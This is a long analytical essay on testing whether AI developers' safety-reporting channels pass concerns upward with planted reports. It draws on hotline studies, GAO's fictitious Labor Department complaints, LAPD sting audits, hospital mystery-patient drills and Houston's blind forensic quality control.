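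Companies also disagreed about the invoice inquiry. Some called the practice a form of fraud, while others saw it as ordinary cash management, provided that the accounts recorded the costs in the right period. Soltes had deliberately left this point vague. Replies signed by a named person had an estimated 18% chance of treating the matter as serious, compared with 4% for other replies. The study does not establish why. Named officers might take more care, or companies might assign cases they already consider serious to named officers.

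This ambiguity did little damage to a study of whether companies respond, but it would ruin a measurement of the reach rate. If an AI developer closed an ambiguous planted case at triage, researchers could not tell whether that was a mistake or a reasonable judgement. Before sending any cases, researchers should have independent experts agree in writing that a competent reader would pass the concern to a decision-maker, and which facts in the message that conclusion depends on.

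Two companies told the sender of the invoice inquiry to take it to human resources. Soltes thinks the hotline staff misclassified a question about the accounts as a problem between an employee and a supervisor. He links this to the kinds of reports hotlines mostly receive. In 2016, 72% of reports to NAVEX's clients concerned workplace matters such as harassment and discrimination. Staff used to such reports could as easily mistake the engineer's warning about the virus filter for a complaint about a careless colleague. The test could not detect this mistake at a company that forwarded the message to the wrong department without telling the sender.

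### A working hotline and a working investigation

Soltes notes that a company can have a working hotline but a broken investigative process, and gives the example of ADT, a large American security company. ADT's forensic audit manager wrote in *Fraud Magazine* that its ethics hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014, nobody adequately investigated those with enough information to act on, and the people handling the allegations did not talk to other departments. During one investigation, the company discovered that more than seven hotline calls over two years had pointed to the same theft scheme, which cost ADT more than $100,000. The manager estimated that following up the first call properly might have kept the loss to $7,000.

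A tester who called ADT's hotline in those years could have found that it worked perfectly, because someone answered, recorded the allegation and stored it.

The 574 timely replies in Soltes's study show that someone at the company, probably in compliance, read the message and wrote back, but not that anyone looked into the matter or that an executive heard of it. Most of the investigations could not begin before the study ended because the companies asked for details and never received them. The study therefore provides good evidence about intake and limited evidence about triage, but it measures almost nothing about escalation.

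A few replies mentioned senior people. One company said it had spoken to its chief financial officer about the invoices, and another had consulted its vice-president of finance for North America. This suggests that a question can reach senior executives at a large company within two weeks. Soltes quotes these replies as examples and does not count them, so they can't be used to calculate how often questions reach executives. A count would also have been unreliable, because a company may consult an executive without telling the reporter, or claim to have consulted one when it has not.

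A third company wrote that it had hired outside forensic experts to analyse the matter. The inquiries were meant to contain too little detail to prompt costly work, but at least one apparently did. Researchers who sent an AI developer a convincing report of a dangerous fault should expect a stronger reaction, and the developer might pull engineers off other safety work. Someone at the developer would need to know about the test and be able to stop it.

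The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) also distinguishes between hotlines and investigations. It gives prosecutors questions about the hotline and separate questions about investigations, including who decides which complaints to investigate, whether the investigators are qualified and independent, and whether the company sets time limits and monitors outcomes. A company could use results like Soltes's to answer the hotline questions well and still have no answers to the questions about investigations.

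### Looking past the reply

Some of the missing evidence already exists in the systems that companies use to manage reports. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, NAVEX gave the accounting researchers Stubben and Welch (2020) data on nearly two million real reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data included how often managers opened the reports, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a high number of reports is more often a good sign than a bad one.

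Anthropic's December 2025 reporting policy also used NAVEX for anonymous reports. If a developer agreed to a test, researchers could ask for the system's record of who opened each planted case and when. This record would be much better evidence than a reply to the tester, but it would omit executives who heard about the concern in a meeting, and it would not show whether people who opened the report had read it. Researchers would also need the text that each person received. Stubben and Welch had no access to reporters' own words, so they could not have seen whether a warning lost its meaning as it was passed up the company.

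Another approach is to check whether the company changes what it does. *Can Firms Be Held to Account in Part With Anonymous Inquiries?* (Adenle, Asante and colleagues, 2025), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an experiment on 234 companies whose official filings listed a Ugandan gold refinery in their supply chain. The US Treasury had sanctioned the refinery in March 2022 for trafficking Congolese gold and financing armed groups.

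Seven weeks before the next filings were due, the researchers sent anonymous inquiries through the hotlines and other reporting channels of two-thirds of the companies, chosen at random. They pointed out the sanctions and asked what the company had done in response. Eighty percent of the companies replied, close to the response rate in Soltes's study, and most did so within 15 days. The researchers then compared the new filings of the companies they had contacted with those of the rest.

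The contacted companies were significantly more likely than the others to have changed what they disclosed about the refinery. Some removed it from the list and others added an explanation. Because the inquiries went to randomly chosen companies, they very probably caused the difference. At the companies that changed their filings for this reason, the message must have reached someone who could change a regulatory filing, or someone who could persuade that person to do so. A reply to a tester could not have shown this. Adenle and colleagues caution that they do not know whether any company changed where it bought its gold.

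The method worked because the problem was real and the filings were public. An invented fault would give an AI developer nothing to correct, and could lead it to delay a product, a harm that a test should avoid. Researchers could instead report a real error in a developer's published safety documents, such as an evaluation result that differs between two of them, and watch for a correction. Because companies also find mistakes on their own, researchers would need to choose at random which errors to report and which to hold back for a time. A correction would show that the report had reached whoever controls the document, who at most developers is probably well below the board.

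## Fictitious complaints to the US Labor Department and the Los Angeles police

Soltes and the gold-refinery researchers tested companies from the outside and could not read their case files, but two American government programmes have been able to check the records. Investigators working for Congress sent invented complaints to the Labor Department and then looked for them in its database. A unit of the Los Angeles police still does much the same with invented complaints about officers.

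### Ten complaints about invented employers

The Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division enforces federal law on the minimum wage, overtime and child labour. In July 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, described 15 cases that the division had handled badly. A House committee then asked GAO to find out whether those cases were exceptions.

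GAO's investigators filed complaints about ten invented businesses with six of the division's offices, which together handled 13 percent of its cases. Some investigators posed as workers, while others posed as the employers, using undercover addresses and telephone numbers and following scripts based on real cases.

The division handles most small complaints by "conciliation", in which someone phones the employer, explains the law and asks for the money. Because GAO's investigators were playing the employer, they could answer these calls and observe a stage that testers usually can't.

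Kutz and Meyer (2009), in *Department of Labor*, the testimony they gave to the committee that March, list what happened to each complaint.

| Invented worker | Complaint | What the division did | In its database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-cleaning clerk, Alabama | Final wages unpaid | Called the employer, who refused to pay, and did not tell the worker | No |
| Meat packer, California | Children using heavy machinery | Nothing that GAO could find | No |
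| Siding installer, California | Final wages unpaid (two workers) | Linked the two complaints, opened an investigation and visited the address | Yes |
| Laundromat clerk, California | Less than minimum wage | Called the employer after five weeks; the employer promised to pay but did not | Yes, as "agreed to pay" |
| Convenience-store clerk, Florida | Final wages unpaid | Ignored seven messages | No |
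| Dishwasher, Florida | Overtime unpaid | Said it would need 8 to 10 months to start, then ignored four calls | No |
| Janitor, Maryland | Less than minimum wage | Lost the first complaint, accepted a second and did not return the employer's calls | No |
| House painter, Texas | Final wages unpaid | Called the employer, who promised to pay and later refused | Yes, as "agreed to pay" |
| Lawn mower, Texas | Less than minimum wage | Turned the worker away, citing a tax-records check that never took place | Yes |
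| Receptionist, Virginia | Less than minimum wage | Accepted the employer's refusal and told the worker he could sue | Yes |

The division handled one of the ten complaints successfully, never recorded five and recorded two as paid when they were not. These results can't give a reliable failure rate, because one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The cases were also not fully independent. Kutz told the committee that several of the worst calls had reached the same employee in Baltimore.

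Of 115 calls to the division's offices, 87 went straight to voicemail. At one office, the recorded greeting ended with 23 seconds of silence before callers could leave a message, long enough that many would have thought the line was dead.

### The meat plant that did not exist

The most serious of the ten complaints was an anonymous voicemail, quoted in the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Education and Labor's *GAO's Undercover Investigation* (2009). The caller reported seeing children working at a meat plant in Modesto, California, called "CP&D Meat Packaging or something like that". The children seemed to be under age and to work all day, probably during school hours, with circular saws and a machine for making hamburger meat.

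The division had told Congress that child-labour complaints were its top priority. Four months after the call, GAO found no record of this complaint in the database, and Kutz and Meyer testified that the division had failed to investigate it.

In June the Labor Department gave a different account in a letter, which is an appendix to GAO's *Department of Labor* (2009), the full report that followed the testimony. According to the letter, an investigator in San Jose wrote down the message the day it arrived and looked for the company online, but the only address was a private mailbox centre. The investigator found nothing more in several business directories and sent the results to a manager, who forwarded them to the district office in Sacramento. Managers there searched again and found six meat companies around Modesto, but not this one. They put an investigator on standby to visit as soon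 as they had a location. They later decided that the tip was not credible, so they did not enter it in the database and planned to do nothing more unless the caller rang again.

GAO replied that nobody had telephoned the company, and that it could not confirm the account because the department had supplied no documents.

If the department's account is true, the tip left on voicemail reached managers in two offices, who correctly concluded that the plant was not real. GAO had counted the complaint among the division's worst failures, although it had gone further up the organisation than most of the others. GAO's investigators missed this because they looked in the database, while the managers had handled the tip by e-mail.

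The managers were still wrong to record nothing, because staff who received a second tip about the same plant might not have known about the first. They also took a risk by dismissing the tip because the company was missing from business directories. An employer who puts children to work on meat saws may avoid being listed.

Staff at an AI developer could expose an invented problem much faster. An engineer who receives a report that the virus filter has stopped can check the logs and see that it is running. Closing the report would then be correct, and scoring it as a failure would be unfair. Researchers could avoid this by planting evidence that survives an obvious check, or by deciding beforehand that closing a case after a proper check counts as handling it correctly. They would also need access to e-mails and chat messages, not just the case-management system, or they could repeat GAO's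 mistake.

### A debt recorded as settled

The house painter's complaint went wrong at a later stage. He told the Dallas office that his employer had not paid his final wages. When an investigator telephoned the employer, the employer promised to pay, and the investigator asked him to fax proof. No fax arrived, but the investigator closed the case as "agreed to pay" without asking again.

Three weeks later the painter called to say that he still had no money. The investigator phoned the employer again and, when asked, told him "there is no penalty" for failing to pay. The employer then refused to pay, and the division told the painter that he could sue. The database still showed that the employer had agreed to pay.

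The Labor Department defended the general method, saying that a conciliation involves no finding of fact and that staff rely on workers to come back if the money does not arrive. This is a reasonable way to deal with many small debts, and the department said it gave managers a chance to secure back wages for about 12,000 workers a year. But the painter and the laundromat clerk both came back, and nobody corrected either record.

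Records like these also made the division's statistics overstate its performance. The committee's chairman recalled the division saying in 2008 that it resolved 93 percent of its cases, with employers agreeing to pay. Kutz answered that the figure was probably overstated.

An AI developer could report an equally flattering figure without anyone lying. Suppose compliance staff close the engineer's report as "resolved" when the responsible team promises to switch the filter back on. If the team then forgets, the company will still count the report as a success in its annual summary. Researchers should therefore check what happened after a case was closed, and some testers should write back to say that the problem is still there.

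### What the case files added

GAO also randomly sampled cases that the division had closed in the year to September 2007. It took 115 of the 10,855 recorded conciliations and 115 of the 21,468 other cases. Most of these other cases were handled more thoroughly than conciliations, and the division could interview witnesses or examine payroll records.

Reviewers read each file and discussed details of selected cases with the investigators. They judged a more thorough case inadequate if, for example, staff took over six months to start it, took over a year to finish it, or did not refer the employer to the department's lawyers when the employer refused to pay. For conciliations, the limits were three months to start and six months to finish.

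By these standards, 5.2 percent of the conciliations and 18.8 percent of the other cases were inadequate. Anyone who saw only these figures might have thought the division was sometimes slow but fairly competent.

GAO then learned from interviews that the sample of conciliations was seriously flawed. The division's south-eastern region, which accounted for 57 percent of recorded conciliations, had told its offices not to record work on unsuccessful ones. The 5.2 percent therefore applied only to recorded conciliations. Nobody could say how many were missing, though Kutz thought there were hundreds and possibly thousands.

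The planted complaints partly filled this gap because GAO could count the five that left no record. Kutz and Meyer concluded from both kinds of evidence that the intake process was seriously flawed, but that complaints were often resolved successfully when staff recorded them and promptly assigned them to an investigator.

The evidence mostly supports this conclusion, but the planted complaints also point to a weakness after intake. The division recorded five of them and handled only one properly, which is much worse than the file samples suggest. The most likely reason is that the division coped well only with cooperative employers, and GAO's invented employers were unusually difficult. Meyer told the committee that most real employers comply once they learn they have broken the law, but all five invented employers who were asked to pay either refused or broke a promise to pay.

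A safety-reporting channel could have the same weakness. Compliance staff might handle a report well until the team it concerns insists that there is no problem. Any test inside a company needs custodians, the few people who know which cases are planted and can stop the test. A custodian on the team that a planted report concerns could deny the problem, as the employer did in GAO's test, and researchers could see whether anyone asks for proof.

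### What changed at the Labor Department

On the day of the March hearing, the Secretary of Labor announced that the division would hire 250 more investigators. In June the department agreed to all five of GAO's recommendations:

- record every complaint that alleges a violation, and the work done on every conciliation, successful or not
- review how staff take and resolve complaints
- consider giving staff better research tools, for instance to check whether an employer is really bankrupt
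- explore access to employers' tax information, with their consent
- monitor whether there are enough staff for the workload

GAO also suggested that Congress pause the two-year limit for wage claims while the division investigates, because its delays were causing workers to lose their chance to sue.

GAO had already made the first recommendation in 2008, when it advised the division to enter all complaints in its database. Meyer told the committee that officials had met GAO's earlier findings with some disbelief but now seemed concerned, and he mentioned the random samples in particular. The recorded calls made a strong impression at the hearing, but a random sample of files is harder to dismiss as bad luck than ten bad calls.

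GAO later marked all five recommendations as implemented. The division rewrote its handbook to require staff to record complaints and failed conciliations, and trained them on the new rules in November 2009. It gave its district offices access to bankruptcy records and signed information-sharing agreements with the tax authority and 14 states. By August 2013 it had hired or selected about 350 investigators. Congress did not change the time limit, and two bills that would have changed it never left committee.

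These changes to rules, tools and staffing make it more likely that a future caller from Modesto would get a case number, but only another round of planted complaints could confirm it. Kutz had offered to run one, but GAO's notes on the recommendations contain no mention of one taking place.

### Undercover complainants in Los Angeles

In 1989 the police chief of Long Beach, a city south of Los Angeles, used telephone calls to test whether his officers took complaints, a question much like the one about AI developers' reporting channels. Community groups had been telling him for two years that officers were not taking complaints. He had assured them otherwise, because the policy required it and he had trained his staff on it. After the test he admitted that "some of our supervisors are not taking complaints," the Los Angeles Times reported in *Long Beach Chief Nets 3 Officers in Phone Sting*.

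The *LA Consent Decree*, a court-enforced settlement between the Department of Justice and the city, later required Los Angeles to run such tests regularly. The city had until July 2001 to start a programme of "sting audits", some random and some aimed at particular officers. One purpose was to find officers who discouraged people from filing complaints or failed to pass complaints on.

LAPD's *Department Manual Volume 3* (2021) requires the police to accept complaints from any source, whether made in person, by telephone, in writing or anonymously. A desk officer who refuses a complaint breaks this rule, so tests with fictitious complaints avoid the ambiguity of Soltes's invoice question.

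A police unit called the Ethics Enforcement Section runs the tests. An undercover officer poses as a member of the public and reports invented misconduct by telephone, by post, at a police station or to an officer on the street. A supervisor should interview the complainant and enter the details in the complaint system. The unit then checks whether a complaint form exists.

The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General (2013), in *Review of the Ethics Enforcement Section Quarterly Reports, Calendar Year 2012*, describes two tests that officers failed. In one, a desk officer wrongly told the caller he had to come to the station to complain. In the other, the desk officer never gave the caller a chance to speak to a supervisor. Neither call led to a complaint form. Both callers had spoken to a police officer about their complaint, and might have believed they had done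 all they could.

The Ethics Enforcement Section ran 153 tests in the year to June 2014, according to the inspector general's *Review of Ethics Enforcement Section Tests Fiscal Year 2013/2014* (2015). Of these, 52 tested complaint intake, while most looked for other problems, such as theft or unlawful searches.

| Intake tests | Pass | Pass with comments | Fail | Attempt or inconclusive | Total |
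|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| Aimed at a named officer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

"Pass with comments" means the officer may have passed, but the test revealed a training issue, which the section reported to the officer's commander. An "attempt" is a test that could not go ahead, for instance because the officer was on holiday.

The random tests are the better guide to how an ordinary complainant would fare, because they test whoever answers. About 9 percent of them failed. The targeted tests investigate suspicions about individuals, and a single pass does little to clear anyone, since an officer who turns away one complainant in five would still pass 80 percent of the time.

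### Missing telephone numbers and the question of blame

In 11 of the 52 intake tests, the complainant's telephone number was missing from the complaint system, which may leave an investigator unable to reach the complainant. In the past, the section would probably have failed the officers responsible. But it had discovered a software fault that sometimes deleted the number if an officer saved it together with other details, so it could not tell whether an officer had forgotten to enter the number or the software had deleted it. It gave two of these tests a pass and nine a pass with comments.

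This was fair to the officers, but it makes the results look better than they were for complainants. Only four of the 52 tests counted as fails. Adding the 11 tests with phone numbers missing because of the software gives 15, or 29 percent, in which the police either mishandled the complaint or recorded it without a way to call the person back.

An AI developer should also keep these two figures separate. A case lost to a software fault still lowers the reach rate. That is separate from whether a particular person did something wrong, which a planted case often can't show.

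In the Los Angeles programme, when an officer fails a test, the section generally opens a misconduct complaint against that officer. This is sometimes justified. In 2012, for example, one officer received a five-day suspension after he failed to write a traffic collision report in a test aimed at him.

In another case from 2012, an undercover officer reported a burglary from a car, and the desk officer wrote the report and handed over a copy. The section later found that the report had never received a record number, so it failed the desk officer and opened a misconduct complaint. The investigation cleared the desk officer, who had passed the report to the watch commander as the rules required. The section had blamed the last person its tester saw, but the problem arose later.

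At the House hearing on the Labor Department, the committee's senior Republican wanted to identify the employees who kept making mistakes. The department asked GAO for names so that it could arrange training, counselling or discipline, and Kutz agreed to supply them. Individual blame was clearly right for the investigator who turned away the complainant who mowed lawns. That investigator claimed to have checked the employer's income in a tax database, but the division has no access to that database, and the invented employer had never filed a tax return. GAO referred the matter to the department's inspector general.

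Most of the other failures had causes that replacing staff would not have removed. The Alabama office followed regional policy when it did not record the complaint, and the dishwasher in Miami faced a backlog of 8 to 10 months.

Researchers at an AI developer should therefore trace a lost case through every step before naming anyone, and the company should agree beforehand not to discipline staff for honest mistakes in a test. Such discipline would be unfair, and if triage staff could lose their jobs for holding back one serious report, their safest choice would be to send everything upwards. The reach rate would rise to nearly 100 percent, but the board would receive so many trivial reports that it would overlook the serious ones. The company could still discipline staff for deliberate lies, such as the invented tax check, without creating this incentive.

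### Testing from outside and testing from within

GAO answers to Congress and had no reason to protect the Labor Department. It could play recordings of the worst calls at a public hearing, so the department's leaders had to respond. Unlike most outside testers, it also had the authority to search the division's database. A university team would need permission to search an AI developer's database, and the developer could withdraw that permission if the early results were embarrassing.

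GAO's test is weak because it was run only once. The Los Angeles section tests complaint intake every year, so it can check whether a repair has worked. The police expected to upgrade the complaint system in April 2015, and later tests could show whether telephone numbers were still disappearing. Frequent random tests may also change behaviour, because a desk officer who knows that any caller could be a colleague has a reason to treat every caller properly. The published figures can't confirm this effect. Officers failed about 7 percent of intake tests in 2012 and 8 percent in the year to June 2014, but each figure is based on only a handful of failures.

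An internal unit can also be slow or too lenient with its colleagues. The section took a year to begin testing an officer suspected of failing to take complaints, and three and a half years to begin testing another accused of discourtesy. It did not record what the tested officers said, because the city attorney had advised that secret recordings might break California law.

The decree with the Department of Justice dealt with part of this problem by giving outsiders a role. The police chief had to send the results of every sting audit to the Police Commission, which oversees the police department, and to the Commission's inspector general within two weeks of receiving them. The inspector general then evaluated the quality of the tests. The Commission had to consider whether the results called for a change of policy and take them into account in its annual evaluation of the chief.

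For 2012, the inspector general examined 41 of the section's 72 tests and disagreed with two of the grades. The section had graded one of those two tests a fail after money went missing from a police station, although 13 days of hidden-camera footage showed no theft. The inspector general thought the result should have been "inconclusive". For the year to June 2014, the inspector general reviewed all 153 tests and found that the section had classified them correctly.

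The Los Angeles intake tests are narrower than GAO's because they stop once the complaint is in the system, so they do not show whether anyone investigates it properly. The decree covered investigations separately by requiring both the police and the inspector general to review random samples of them. Like GAO, Los Angeles combined planted complaints with file samples, but it did so regularly.

The programme also seems to have outlasted the decree that created it. The LAPD's website still lists the Ethics Enforcement Section as part of a division that conducts integrity audits.

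Kutz suggested at the hearing that agencies could test themselves in this way, with a quality-control unit that makes calls to see how staff handle them. Anthropic has promised to test its hotline periodically and could expand those tests into such a programme, since it already has staff who could send the planted reports. To match Los Angeles, it would also need someone outside the compliance team to check the grading, and a rule that the results go to the board even when they are bad.

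## Unannounced tests that the institution agreed to: hospitals and a crime laboratory

Researchers who ask an organisation's permission to see its records risk spoiling the test, because the people who handle the cases could hear about the request. Health officials in New York and a crime laboratory in Houston avoided this problem by telling only a few people. Managers agreed to the tests, but the receptionists, nurses and analysts did not know which patients or pieces of evidence were fake.

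### Actors in New York's emergency departments

One patient with measles can infect a whole waiting room, so emergency staff need to recognise the danger quickly, mask the patient and move them to a separate room. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes how the city tested whether staff did this between December 2015 and May 2016. The city invited 50 hospitals to take part, and 49 agreed. At each hospital, at most two employees, whom the programme called trusted agents, knew about the visit. They helped to arrange it and acted as custodians.

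An actor walked into the emergency department and reported symptoms that suggested either measles or MERS, a serious viral infection. For measles, the actor reported a fever and a rash after a trip to Europe, and wore make-up that imitated the rash. For MERS, the actor reported a fever and breathing problems after a trip to the Middle East. An evaluator came in separately with a trusted agent and timed what the staff did.

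New York City's *Mystery Patient Drill Exercise Plan* (2016), a template issued a few months later, gives more detail. The evaluator can pose as a vendor or a visiting colleague, and phones the actor when it is time to walk in. The actors are also prepared for the most obvious check, a nurse taking their temperature. In the measles story, the actor explains his normal temperature by saying he took Tylenol a few hours ago. GAO had no similar explanation for its invented meat plant. A planted report about the virus filter would need one, such as a reason why the current logs look normal.

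### When to stop a drill

A drill normally ended after a clinician first evaluated the actor. If the actor waited more than 30 minutes without triage, the team stopped the drill and counted it as a failure. The later template cut this limit to 20 minutes and added a 40-minute limit for an actor waiting in isolation to see a clinician.

The template also lets either the actor or the trusted agent stop a drill at any point. It gives these examples of when an actor might do so:

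- staff are about to give the actor medication or do something invasive, such as putting in a drip
- someone tells the local media about a possible outbreak
- staff start moving other patients in a way that could compromise their care

Real emergencies take priority over the drill. Staff only pretend to report the case to the health department, and the hospital is supposed to delete the actor's record afterwards.

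An AI developer would need both kinds of rule, but should score them differently. If a custodian stops a test because an executive is about to delay a product launch, the concern has reached someone with authority, and researchers should count the test as a success. It would also be harder than in a hospital to know when to stop. An actor in a hospital bed can see the nurse coming with a needle, but a tester who has e-mailed a safety team can't see it pulling engineers off other work, so at least one custodian would have to be someone who would notice that.

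*No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) describes a related programme at community health centres. If nobody had seen the actor after 15 minutes, a trusted agent told the triage staff to call the patient, without mentioning a drill, so that the team could still observe how the clinic isolated the patient. Likewise, if nobody picks up a planted report, researchers could have it passed on to test the later stages, provided that they still record the failure at intake.

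### What the hospitals did

A hospital passed a drill if its staff both masked and isolated the actor, which happened in 74 of the 95 drills (78 percent). Nineteen of the 49 hospitals failed at least once. The pass rate was higher for MERS (83 percent) than for measles (74 percent), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Only 36 percent of staff cleaned their hands.

Asking about recent travel was the best predictor of success. Staff masked and isolated the actor in 71 of the 81 drills in which they asked, but in only 3 of the 14 in which they didn't. Foote and colleagues suggest that asking every patient about travel could prevent infections. The question probably explains some of the gap, because actors gave their symptoms when prompted, and staff who never asked about the trip may never have heard of it. Some of the gap may also exist because careful staff do everything better.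 A developer's reporting form could ask directly whether a safeguard has failed and whether a release is close, instead of relying on the engineer to mention both.

The questions that staff ask can also become outdated. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes new drills that the city's health department and a public hospital ran in early 2026 in New York, New Jersey and the U.S. Virgin Islands. This time the actor played a patient with pink eye, a fever and a cough who had not travelled. If anyone asked about contact with sick people, the actor replied, "Does a sick bird count?" and described trying to rescue a duck in Central Park, which pointed to avian flu. Staff asked about travel in 58 of the 73 drills, but on arrival they asked about sick or dead animals in only seven.

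The table compares emergency departments in the two sets of drills, leaving out the clinics and urgent care centres that also took part in 2026.

| | 2015–16 (95 drills) | 2026 (42 drills) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff masked the actor | 88% | 86% |
| Staff isolated the actor | 80% | 57% |
| Staff did both | 78% | 55% |
| Median time to mask | 1.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Median time to isolation | 8.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

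The comparison does not show that emergency departments got worse, because the stories and the hospitals were different. Speed alone is a poor measure because the median time to isolation leaves out everyone whom staff never isolated. That median was only a minute longer in 2026, even though staff isolated far fewer actors. A developer that claims to escalate concerns within two days could likewise be leaving out most of the concerns it received.

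The 2026 drills also covered something close to escalation. In 40 of the 73 (55 percent), the clinical team informed the facility's infection-control specialists or planned to. Because this figure includes teams that only planned to, the share of drills in which a warning would have reached the specialists may be lower.

### Mock evidence in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center is a public laboratory, independent of the police, that analyses evidence mainly for the Houston Police Department. Like other accredited laboratories, it gives its analysts proficiency tests, which they know are tests. The center's *Quality Manual* (2025) distinguishes these from "blind quality control", in which the laboratory submits made-up cases as if they were real.

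The laboratory's Quality Division makes most of the mock cases. It reports to the laboratory's executives and is separate from the sections that do the analysis. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. For a drink-driving case, the division buys tubes of blood with a known alcohol concentration and puts them in the kit that police officers use. Staff invent a driver and a licence number, choose a street address in Houston and take a genuine case number from the police records system. The kit then goes through the police property room, where it gets the usual barcode.

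Each request for analysis has to come from a real police officer, so several officers let the laboratory use their names. The Quality Division tells an officer each time it uses their name, because an analyst might call with a question and the officer would otherwise know nothing about the case.

Mock fingerprint cases are harder to set up, because examiners search for the prints in police databases. Volunteers on the laboratory's staff supply the prints, and the local database holds them under invented names. All the mock cases with fingerprints are burglaries, car thefts and other nonviolent crimes, because the laboratory searches prints from those crimes in the local database only, which keeps the fake evidence out of state and federal records. A planted safety concern could also spread into records such as a developer's quarterly report to its directors, and a custodian would have to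 be able to remove it.

### Who knows which cases are fake

The Quality Division tracks every mock case, but who else knows varies by section. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law-review article based on interviews at the laboratory, the staff who deliver blood samples did not originally know which were mock samples. One staff member put several with nearly consecutive case numbers in the same rack, and the analyst recognized them as mock samples. The delivery staff now get a list so that they can keep the mock samples apart.

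In the firearms section, the person who assigns the cases does not know which are fake. The manager helps make the fake evidence and also reviews the results. Her involvement is practical, because few other people could judge whether a bullet is a fair test, but it means that she grades her own section. Similarly, a developer's head of safety might be the best person to write a realistic planted concern, but should not also decide whether their own team handled it well.

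Houston's analysts know about the programme because the Quality Division explained it to them beforehand, and managers promised to treat any problems it revealed like other quality incidents. Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) announced an expansion of the programme in a press release. New York's front-line staff had less warning in 2015 and 2016, but the team told those involved about each drill in a debriefing immediately afterwards. In both places, the institution agreed to the testing, and staff were not asked to consent individually to each test.

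### What the mock cases found

By the end of 2018 the laboratory had submitted 973 mock cases, and analysts had completed 901. The laboratory rated all 901 satisfactory, partly because of how it defines the term.

In one drug case, for example, a ticked box on the submission form asked for a fingerprint examination of the packaging. The supervisor and the analyst both missed it, and the analyst ran the drug test, which voided the fingerprint request. A drug case counts as satisfactory if the analyst reports the expected substance, so the lost request did not affect the score. The laboratory noticed the mistake and added a third person to check whether the box was ticked. Similarly, an expert at an AI developer could judge a danger correctly but forget to tell the executive in charge of the release, and the case would count as a success if researchers scored only the expert's judgement.

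The firearms section shows a different problem with the definition. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) analysed 51 mock cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never declared a false match or ruled out a true one. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of 558 comparisons (40 percent), although every comparison was in fact either a match or a mismatch. They gave this answer for 31 percent of the true matches and 74 percent of the true mismatches.

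The laboratory deliberately chose hard cases, and it accepts "inconclusive" as a correct answer if the marks are too poor for a firmer one. Caution makes sense when a false match could help to convict an innocent person, but in a safety channel it can be the more dangerous choice. If compliance staff reply that they need more information about the virus filter, and are still gathering it when the new model comes out twelve days later, the channel has failed. Researchers should decide before the test how long staff can leave a question unresolved.

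Some unexpected results came from mistakes by the people who made the cases. One analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine in a sample that was meant to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the Quality Division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. Researchers who get an unexpected answer from a developer should check their own planted case first.

The mock cases also helped when equipment failed. In 2016 a refrigerator holding 529 toxicology samples broke down, leaving them at room temperature for almost four hours. Sixteen were mock samples whose alcohol concentrations had not changed, so the laboratory had good reason to trust the real ones.

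### How often analysts spotted a fake

Unusually, the Houston laboratory counted how often its staff recognized the tests. The table covers September 2015 to December 2018 and excludes 40 firearms cases in which examiners knew they were taking part in a special check.

| Section | Mock cases completed | Spotted | Share spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
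| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 861 | 51 | 6% |

Small details gave the fake cases away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the Quality Division's staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples had almost identical chemical readings. Another found fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold one. A firearms examiner correctly identified a fake case because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun.

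The laboratory learned these details by rewarding analysts for spotting mock cases. An analyst who correctly reports a mock case gets a $10 gift card from the director, and one who mistakes a real case for a mock owes the director $1. Hundl and colleagues say that analysts must explain their reasons, which the Quality Division uses to improve later mock cases. They also acknowledge that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. The count includes only the suspicions that analysts reported, so the true share could be higher.

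Treating a real warning as a test would be the more worrying mistake for a safety channel. Houston's figures are somewhat reassuring, since the director had collected only a couple of dollars in the first four years, but analysts may have kept quiet unless they were sure. A developer that offered a similar reward should require staff to finish handling a report before saying they think it is fake.

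Planted cases would probably also be harder to hide at a developer. Houston aims for mock cases to make up about 5 percent of its work. At that rate, a developer that received 40 serious safety reports a year could plant only two. If it planted 20, a third of all the reports would be fake, and staff would soon have reason to doubt each new one.

Under New York's template, the team asks staff in the debriefing whether they knew or suspected that the patient was an actor. Neither set of published hospital results includes the answers, and Kyaw and colleagues acknowledge that some staff may have found out in advance.

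### Whether agreeing in advance changes behaviour

People seem to perform differently when they know that a case is a test. Hundl and colleagues cite a national study from 1977 that sent laboratories some samples labelled as tests and others disguised as routine work. The laboratories made more errors on the disguised samples, both false positives and false negatives.

It is less clear how people act when they know only that some future case will be a test. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* assumes that this knowledge improves analysts' work, but the evidence is no better than it is for the Los Angeles desk officers. Houston told its analysts about the blind tests before starting them, so it can't compare the results with blind tests from before they knew.

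The hospitals had more opportunity to prepare for a specific danger. In 2026 each facility's coordinator received a one-page handout on avian flu after scheduling a drill, and the organisers encouraged training. Staff still failed to mask and isolate the actor in 40 percent of the drills. Whatever preparation took place often did not reach the security guards and receptionists at the front desk, who were usually the first to meet the actor.

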